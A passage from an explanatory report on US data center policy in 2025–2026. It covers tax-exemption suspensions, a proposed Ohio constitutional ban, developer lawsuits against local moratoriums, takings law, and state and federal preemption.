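|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Budget law | Governor's directive to the commerce department | Governor's directive to the chair of the tax credit authority |
| Start | July 1, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | After the June 1, 2026, meeting |
| End | June 30, 2029 | No date set | No date set, but tied to a legislative study |
| Existing exemptions | Continue | Continue | Continue |
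| Revenue at stake | $57 million in new revenue over three years | About $160 million in exemptions for each year of new agreements, at the 2025 rate | More than $1 billion a year, mostly from existing exemptions |

Ohio's pause will do little to reduce the cost that prompted it, because that cost came from data centers that already have the exemption and can keep buying servers tax-free. To recover much of the money soon, Ohio would have to tax replacement servers, as Washington does, or end exemptions it has already granted.

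### Virginia keeps its exemption

In Virginia, companies that invest enough and create enough jobs can buy computer equipment and software tax-free until 2035. The state Senate's budget, Senate Bill 30, would have ended this exemption on January 1, 2027. Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed the change and argued about it publicly with Senator L. Louise Lucas.

Suppose the company in the earlier example had opened its data center in Virginia in 2024. It would have expected to replace its servers tax-free in 2029 and 2034. Under the Senate's budget it would have owed tax both times, or $125 million at the example's 6.25 percent. The company could fairly complain that it had chosen Virginia partly because of the exemption. The Senate could answer that no state should have to give up that much revenue for eight more years because it misjudged how fast an industry would grow.

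By late June the Senate had proposed a fee on data centers instead, while the House preferred a study. The final budget kept the exemption and added the two-year tax on data centers' electricity. McGuireWoods calls that tax the first of its kind. It applies to data centers already running, so it can raise money much faster than a halt on new exemptions. The tax is capped at $600 million a year, more than ten times what Arizona expects from its halt over three years.

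### A constitutional ban on Ohio's ballot

DeWine's pause leaves construction legal, but Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group of residents, is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would permanently ban large data centers. According to Journal-News' *New data center ban amendment proposal to start gathering signatures*, the ban would cover any facility used "primarily or exclusively for digital information services" with a monthly demand or peak load above 25 MW, equal to the average demand of about 21,000 homes. It would also cover existing buildings converted to that use.

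Ohio's attorney general approved the petition's title and summary on March 26, 2026, and a state board cleared it for signature gathering a week later. According to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026), organizers needed more than 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of Ohio's 88 counties by July 1 to reach the November 2026 ballot. They had 76,626 by late June, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). They now hope for a vote in November 2027, the earliest date still possible.

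The number of signatures they need has since risen. According to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)*, it equals 10 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Kasler (2026) reports in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that turnout in November 2026 set a record.

The volunteers collected about 6,400 signatures a week in their first 12 weeks. At that rate they would need another year, until about the start of July 2027, to reach even the old total. That would leave no margin for invalid signatures or the higher requirement, so they will probably need many more volunteers or paid help.

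If the amendment reaches the ballot, it needs only a simple majority to pass. Kasler reports that Ohio voters sided against data centers in the November election, which suggests that collecting enough signatures would be harder than winning the vote. Once the ban was in the constitution, the legislature couldn't change it without voters' approval, much as Monterey Park's council can't repeal Measure NDC. Ohio could also no longer let companies build as long as they pay the tax, an option that Arizona, Illinois and DeWine all kept.

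### From incentives to restrictions

In the summer of 2025, Tim Bernard reviewed 308 data center bills from the previous few years for the website Tech Policy Press. About 98 of them, or 32 percent, would have created or increased incentives. A year later, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviewed 473 bills from the 2026 legislatures. Only about 54, or 11 percent, offered incentives, and many of those rewarded companies for reducing harm, for example by capturing waste heat.

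The share of incentive bills fell partly because lawmakers introduced many more bills of other kinds. If they had introduced 98 incentive bills again, the share would still have dropped to about 21 percent. It fell further because they proposed fewer incentives.

The comparison is rough. Bernard's first set covers several years, while the second covers sessions that in some states began in early 2025, so some bills may be in both. Both sets also include bills in Congress. Bernard did the later tracking for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, and someone else might have sorted borderline bills differently. But these problems are unlikely to explain a drop from a third to a ninth.

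Of the 47 measures that Bernard counted as enacted by the end of July 2026, nine cut existing incentives and two, both from April 2025, increased them. Maine Governor Janet Mills opposed a strict pause and vetoed the moratorium, but McGuireWoods reports that she then signed LD 713, which bars data centers from the state's business development tax incentives. Pennsylvania kept its sales tax exemption but now requires new applicants to meet the conditions in Governor Shapiro's August order.

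Some voters also want a say in local incentives. Port Washington, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote before a project worth more than $10 million can benefit from tax incremental financing. Under this arrangement, a city pays for a project's infrastructure with the extra property tax the project brings in.

### Does losing a tax break slow building as much as a permit pause?

A permit pause stops every project it covers, however profitable, while losing the exemption stops only projects that can't bear the extra cost. The company in the example must earn at least $200 million a year to recover the price of its servers over five years, or $212.5 million with sales tax. The tax might stop a project that was barely worthwhile without it, but one expected to earn $300 million a year would still go ahead.

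The tax has more effect on which state a company chooses. If two states could supply power on the same day, few companies would pay an extra $250 million over 20 years to build in the one without an exemption. But if that state could connect the data center a year sooner, the company might well accept an average of $12.5 million a year in tax to earn $200 million or more in the year it gained. So while power is scarce, the tax break probably matters less than the wait for a connection.

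Climate Jobs Illinois, which represents 15 unions, said Pritzker's pause would send billions of dollars and thousands of jobs to Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio, Fortune (2026) reports. Ohio is a weak example because DeWine had stopped considering new exemptions there nine days earlier. The group argued more convincingly that the data centers would draw on the same regional grid wherever they went, so the pause would not lower utility bills in Illinois. The same objection applies to a permit pause in Virginia.

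A tax suspension can also prompt some companies to act sooner. Developers had about two weeks to submit an application in Arizona and less than four weeks to sign an agreement in Illinois. Any that succeeded can build with the exemption. Because Arizona's suspension has a fixed end date, a developer there could also start construction in 2027, pay tax on the first servers, and apply for the exemption in 2029 before replacing them, if the state then accepted the data center as new. The sales tax on the first servers would be a much smaller loss than three years without a permit.

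It is too early to measure the effect of the three suspensions, because most data centers under construction in these states probably already have exemptions. Bernard expects that smaller incentives "may do little to slow the pace" of building because the large technology companies want more computing power so badly. That seems right for the country overall, though a town near the Indiana border could still lose a project to Indiana.

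The suspensions can't both raise a lot of money and stop a lot of building, because the state collects the tax only if companies build, and then residents get the noise, water use and power lines they were worried about. Hobbs and Pritzker both complained about lost revenue or higher costs for residents, but neither tried to stop construction. A tax suspension suits that position well, but it is a poor substitute for a moratorium if the aim is to keep a particular data center out.

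Companies will also have less reason to move if more states withdraw their tax exemptions. Governor Greg Abbott has said he will work with lawmakers to repeal the exemption in Texas, which has more data centers than any state except Virginia. The Texas legislature meets in January 2027.

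## Lawsuits and attempts to overrule moratoriums

A moratorium gives developers more to sue over than the loss of a tax break, which still lets them build. It can stop a project after the developer has bought land, obtained permits and spent millions. By August 2026 several developers had gone to court over local bans and pauses, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. One has since won an exemption in North Carolina, and another has lost in Tennessee, at least for now. A Texas county repealed its moratorium before a court could rule on it.

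### Chatham County and a 750 MW project

Chatham County, in central North Carolina, adopted a 12-month moratorium on February 11, 2026. According to its *Data Center Moratorium*, the county wanted to study data centers' effects on water, energy, noise and pollution before permitting any. Eco TIP West, a land development company, already planned a data center of about 750 MW, the average demand of about 625,000 homes, in an industrial park it owns in the county. The data center would be used partly for cryptocurrency mining.

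The company sued on April 23. Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) gives only the company's side, though it quotes county documents and meeting transcripts. The county had zoned the land for heavy industry, which allowed data processing by right if the site had public water and sewer service. In September 2025 Duke Energy, the local utility, asked for the county's confirmation that the zoning allowed the project, and the company requested it in late October. The company's lawyer told the county that his client would lose its place in Duke's queue without a letter by 5:30 p.m. on October 29. The county issued a zoning interpretation that afternoon and confirmed the next day that the company could build by right.

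On January 20, commissioners asked whether a moratorium could cause legal problems. The county manager said it could if there were active applications or projects, but "we don't have that presently." According to the complaint, the company had explained its project to him by phone in October. The company's manager and lawyer described the project again at the February hearing and asked for an exemption. The commissioners adopted the moratorium unanimously without discussing the request.

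North Carolina law allows local moratoriums but requires the government to state:

- what problem it faces and which alternatives it considered
- which approvals it is stopping and how that will help
- when the pause will end and why it needs to last that long
- what it will do during the pause, and on what schedule

Eco TIP argued that Chatham had not met these requirements. The ordinance says only that the county looked for alternatives "but found none". Staff allowed four months for study and six to eight months for changing the zoning text, but the company said the change could take less than 90 days. It also argued that the county couldn't base a zoning pause on water and electricity use, because other bodies decide who gets them. Chatham had also cited noise and pollution, which zoning can address. Many local moratoriums are based partly on electricity use, so a court that accepted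 the company's argument would weaken them.

The company's other main claim was that the moratorium did not apply to its project. State law exempts a developer that has already spent substantial sums in good faith, relying on an earlier valid approval. This legal protection from a change in the rules is a form of vested right. Eco TIP said it had spent more than $11 million since 2022 on permits and preparing the site.

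The company received the zoning letter less than four months before the moratorium and had probably spent most of the money before the letter arrived, which weakens its argument that it relied on the letter. It also cited earlier permits and the county's 2018 rezoning of the site, but a rezoning for heavy industry in general gives a developer less assurance than a permit for a data center. The county's case had a weakness too, because the county had told the company in writing that it could build and had never appealed that interpretation.

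Eco TIP also claimed "permit choice", a state rule that lets a developer follow the rules that were in force when it applied. The county had stopped processing the developer's site plan application, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium*. Such claims can depend on whether the application was complete, which was an issue in the appeal described in the North Carolina Judicial Branch's *Ashe County v. Ashe Cnty. Plan. Bd*.

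A state judge has since exempted the developer from the moratorium, according to the headline of Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*, but according to the article's summary, the judge rejected the moratorium itself. If the ruling is only an exemption, other developers still have to wait until the moratorium expires in February 2027 (WFAE, 2026). Either way, the county no longer controls the timing of the one large project it knew about, unless a higher court reverses the ruling.

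### Other North Carolina counties weigh the risk

The risk of a lawsuit has influenced other counties. Forsyth County's commissioners rejected a pause after their attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Chowan County's commissioners also debated the risk but voted 3–2 on November 23 to adopt a one-year pause. Their ordinance exempts projects with valid approvals and sets a schedule for study, drafting and public workshops (Layton, 2026, *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers*).

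Doing nothing also carries legal risk. Chowan's planner explained that the county's zoning did not mention data centers, so staff would have to fit a proposed one into an existing category or declare it unlike any use in the ordinance. A developer or its neighbors could challenge either decision.

On October 28, the chair of Chatham's board joined environmental activists in asking Governor Josh Stein for a statewide moratorium. Organizers counted Chatham as the sixth county to make this request (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). Forsyth was among the first five. A county that fears a lawsuit has reason to prefer a statewide moratorium, because the state would then have to defend it.

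### Why the Nashville suit failed

Atlanta-based DC BLOX planned two data centers on more than 23 acres next to the Nashville Zoo. The city's zoning administrator had found that the zoning in force when the company applied for permits allowed a data center, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). Nashville Scene reports that at its July 21 meeting, after months of protest, the Metro Council unanimously paused all data center permits until December 1 and adopted strict permanent rules.

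The company sued in federal court on August 11, calling the pause a "targeted attack". Techstrong IT reports that the company claimed vested rights under Tennessee law, alleged violations of due process and equal protection, and said Nashville had treated another pending data center application differently. The company also said it had secured the necessary permits before the rules changed, according to the Nashville Banner. On these facts, its case looked at least as strong as Eco TIP's.

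But a federal judge largely dismissed the suit in October, Akers reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, which appears to cover the same ruling, reports that the complaint was inconsistent about what kind of property interest the developer was asserting. A due process claim has to identify what the government took away. A developer might claim that it owns the land, already holds a permit, or has a right to a future permit, and each claim requires a different argument. If the complaint switches between them, the judge can't tell which argument to test.

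The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can correct its complaint and sue again. The judge did not rule that Nashville's moratorium was lawful in every respect, and a better complaint might succeed.

Eco TIP sued in state court under a North Carolina statute that lists the projects a moratorium can't stop, so it could win an exemption without proving that the county had violated the Constitution. DC BLOX brought constitutional claims, which are usually harder for developers to win.

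Eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, may have been a bigger problem for DC BLOX than the pause. Early on August 5, the council voted 27–5 to let the city use it to acquire the site, according to CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026). The government must pay for what it takes, so DC BLOX would receive compensation, which a pause normally doesn't provide, but would lose the site permanently.

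### What developers have to prove

States differ on when a developer gains a vested right. Many require a valid permit and substantial construction or spending, while some protect a developer as soon as it files a complete application. Buying land in the hope of a permit is rarely enough.

A lawsuit in Hawkins County, Tennessee, concerns whether a developer can gain a vested right to build where no building permit is required. ExoticRidge, a cryptocurrency company from Kentucky, wanted to build an 8 MW bitcoin mine there, according to WUOT (2026), but the county banned data centers in late 2025. The county has no zoning code and does not require building permits. ExoticRidge (2026) therefore argues in its complaint that it gained a vested right by acquiring equipment and relying on an air permit. The argument is reasonable, since the company had no building permit to obtain. But if buying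 some equipment were enough, a developer could quickly protect itself after hearing that a ban was coming.

Procedural due process requires notice and a fair hearing before the government takes away someone's property. A law that applies to everyone usually needs only the normal legislative process, so a developer can't demand a personal hearing before a state passes a moratorium. Substantive due process forbids arbitrary rules, but courts normally uphold an economic regulation if lawmakers could rationally have thought it served a legitimate purpose.

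The Beacon Center of Tennessee, the think tank representing ExoticRidge, argues that Hawkins County's ban has no rational connection to health or safety. That is hard to prove because data centers are noisy and many run diesel generators. The center also argues that the county passed what amounted to a zoning ordinance without the notice and public comment that zoning requires. If the county did skip those steps, the second argument is stronger, because a court could strike down the ban without judging whether it was wise.

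Equal protection requires the government to treat similar people alike, but it leaves lawmakers wide freedom to regulate one industry before another. ExoticRidge's complaint that the county left more harmful industries alone is therefore weak. But in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the US Supreme Court allowed a single property owner to sue a government for treating it differently from similar owners without a rational reason. DC BLOX's claim about the other application fits this rule, although the two projects would have to be very similar.

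A statewide size threshold would probably survive this test because lawmakers have to draw the line somewhere, even if a 51 MW data center may hardly differ from a 49 MW one. Other developers, such as the one at Loring, would have a better argument against an exemption for a single named project, like the one Governor Janet Mills wanted for Jay, Maine.

### When a pause becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a rule that removes all economic use of land is normally a taking automatically. For less severe rules, courts use the test from *Penn Central* (1978) and weigh:

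- how much money the owner loses
- how far the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind the investment
- what kind of government action it is, such as a physical invasion or a general rule for the public good

The most important case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). A regional agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the water. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their property during the pause. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3, reasoning that courts must consider the whole life of the property, including the years after the pause, and that land recovers its value when a temporary restriction ends.

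The ruling still allowed owners to seek compensation for a moratorium through a *Penn Central* claim. The majority wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but declined to set one year as a limit because that could push officials into hurried planning. The dissenters thought a government shouldn't avoid paying owners by labeling a long ban temporary.

Hill County, Texas, adopted a pause of up to one year in May 2026, and a developer sued it for $100 million on May 27. According to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the lawsuit includes both kinds of takings claim, automatic and *Penn Central*, as well as a due process claim and an argument that the county had no authority to adopt the pause. *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) also accuses the county judge, who heads the county government, and two commissioners of violating their oaths of office.

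On June 4, two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners unanimously repealed it and replaced it with a checklist for developers. The county judge told The Texas Tribune (2026) that he still considered the moratorium a success and that the checklist had a firmer legal basis. K&L Gates (2026) wrote that the hurried repeal appeared to validate the suit.

A rural county may not be able to risk a $100 million judgment even if it expects to win, so the repeal does not show that the developer would have won that amount. Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, an automatic taking claim over a pause of up to one year looks weak. The argument that the county had no authority to impose the pause was much stronger because Texas counties generally lack the power to block development.

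A judge in Hood County, Texas, dismissed a developer lawsuit that sought automatic approval of two data center projects, so the county could continue reviewing them (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

### A one-year pause and a three-year pause

Suppose a site is worth $100 million to a developer that can start building today and expects a 10 percent annual return. A pause that only delays the project would reduce the site's present value.

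| Length of the pause | Value today | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | None |
| One year, as in New York's Act | $90.9 million | 9 percent |
| 32 months, as at Lake Tahoe | $77.6 million | 22 percent |
| Three years, as in Virginia's SB 843 | $75.1 million | 25 percent |

Courts have accepted much larger losses. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld zoning that a company said had cut the value of its land by about three quarters. During a data center pause, the landowner can also use the site for something else, such as a warehouse or a factory. Most of the owners at Lake Tahoe could not do that. Neither pause in the table is likely to be an automatic taking.

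The three-year pause carries more risk under *Penn Central*. It exceeds the period in *Tahoe-Sierra* by only four months, but a state would have to explain why it needed that long. Data center developers also plan to build quickly, while the trial court in *Tahoe-Sierra* found that owners held their lots for an average of 25 years before building. A developer that lost its tenant or its place in the interconnection queue could lose far more than the table shows.

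A statewide law would avoid some of the claims that local governments face. North Carolina's list of required statements binds only local governments, and a legislature can make an exception to its own vested rights statute. States are generally immune from damages under the federal civil rights law that Eco TIP used against Chatham, although they must pay for a taking. The Constitution would still protect a developer that had a permit and had built much of its project.

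Most of the pause bills limit this last risk. Maine's LD 307 left existing permits in force, and New York's Act exempts projects already under construction. Virginia's SB 843 carries more legal risk because it could leave finished buildings without electricity. Even so, the developer would need to show that it had a right to the missing state approvals, not just that it expected to receive them.

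A pause without an end date is harder to defend than one with a fixed date. *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville* describes how Nashville had refused since mid-2022 to process a building permit for an empty site, unrelated to data centers, although the application followed all zoning rules. In August 2026, the federal appeals court ruled that the owner's takings and due process claims were ready for a court to hear and sent the case back to the trial court, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. The owner has not won yet, but Nashville can no longer avoid the claims by arguing that it hasn't made a final decision.

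### Can New York's governor pause permits alone?

New York's executive order, which the legislature never approved, holds back permits until a statewide study is finished. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* describes the pause as lasting up to one year, which is how long Governor Hochul expects the study to take. The law firm thinks lawsuits are likely over vested rights, contracts, pending applications and the governor's authority. Nobody had sued when the firm published the analysis in summer 2026.

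A governor can direct state agencies but can't create new law. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down an order that made state employees file financial disclosures the legislature had not required. A developer could argue that Hochul's permit moratorium likewise has no basis in legislation. The state could answer that she has only told the Department of Environmental Conservation to use its existing discretion and finish an environmental study before it decides on permits.

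State law sets deadlines for DEC to decide on complete permit applications, and an applicant can demand a decision if the agency misses one. The order avoids the most obvious conflict with those deadlines by letting DEC continue processing applications that were complete before July 14. A developer that applied later has a better case if DEC refuses to process an otherwise complete application. DEC could respond that an application isn't complete until the required environmental review has taken place. A court would then have to decide whether that review can include an unfinished study of the whole industry.

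New York took a similar approach to high-volume hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting natural gas. Starting in 2008, it withheld permits while DEC carried out a statewide environmental review. Landowners and a bankrupt gas company's trustee sued to force DEC to finish the review, but a state trial judge dismissed their suits in 2014. The judge found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case, so the ruling left the governor's power largely untested. The hold lasted until 2015, when the state banned the practice. Developers therefore have reason to worry that the data center study could take much longer than a year.

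The legislature's bill could help either side, because it shows that lawmakers also want a pause but chose a 20 MW threshold and a fixed one-year period. If Hochul vetoes the bill and keeps her order, a developer could argue that she has replaced the legislature's policy with her own. If she signs it, the state will have clear authority for a one-year pause, though not necessarily for an order that lasts longer.

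### When a state overrules its towns

States already limit local moratoriums in several ways. North Carolina makes counties justify them and exempts certain projects. Texas gives most counties too little power over land use to adopt a moratorium, and Virginia's strict version of Dillon's Rule has a similar effect.

West Virginia's House Bill 2014, a 2025 law, bars counties and cities from enforcing zoning, noise and other land-use rules against data centers and microgrids that the state has certified. A town there can't use a moratorium to stop a certified project. This is preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides a lower one. The law also leaves the host county only about 30 percent of the property tax on a certified data center.

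States could model more laws of this kind on their housing laws. Many states have overridden local zoning to allow more apartments and backyard homes, because state lawmakers tend to care more about growth and less about one neighborhood's objections. Christian Britschgi argued in Reason in September 2026 that this approach is unlikely to work for data centers, because large majorities now oppose them in their communities and governors who once welcomed them are issuing restrictions of their own.

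The timing supports him, since West Virginia passed its law before data centers drew much public attention, and South Dakota's legislature voted the following year to protect local bans.

Preemption could still return in a milder form. A state might adopt strict rules on noise, water and electricity costs and then bar towns from rejecting projects that meet them. Developers would gain certainty, and lawmakers could tell residents that they had acted. Residents might not accept this, since some want no data center nearby under any rules.

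### What Washington can override

President Trump supports data centers and wrote on August 31 that communities should "let Data Reign". But a president can't cancel a zoning ordinance with an executive order. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a rule based on such an act can override state or local law.

Trump's July 2025 order on data centers deals mostly with federal permits and money. It covers projects that need more than 100 MW, cost at least $500 million or serve national security, and it directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews. According to MultiState, the order does not override state permits, zoning or energy rules. States that run their own air permit programs have also kept their own schedules. A project could finish its federal reviews early and still have to wait for a county moratorium to end.

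The federal government has more control over its own land because local zoning usually doesn't apply there. In July 2025, the Department of Energy selected four of its sites for AI data centers. That could help some developers, but it doesn't help a company that owns private land in a town with a ban.

A separate order in December 2025 criticized state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list those it objected to. MultiState found in April that the department had not published the list. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI rules, but told the drafters to leave out state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The administration's main effort to preempt state AI law therefore largely excluded data center moratoriums.

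Several large developers signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge with the White House in March 2026, promising to pay for the new power generation they need. The pledge addresses one of the main arguments for a pause, but nobody can enforce it, and states kept writing their own rules.

Congress could forbid data center bans while letting towns regulate noise and distance from homes. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 took a similar approach to cell towers. It left decisions about towers with local governments but barred them from prohibiting wireless service or rejecting towers over radio emissions that met federal limits. The bill by Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, is narrower. According to Reason, it would reduce federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power, which would not by itself override a local moratorium.

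In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would instead stop construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment. It would also restrict exports of computing equipment to countries without similar protections, to discourage companies from building abroad.

No state alone can stop developers from avoiding its pause by moving to Ohio or Texas, but a national pause would. It would also block data centers in towns that want them. Because it would end only when Congress agreed on new laws, it could last for years, and developers would have a stronger takings argument than they would against a pause with a fixed date. The bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, so it has little chance of becoming law while he is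 president.
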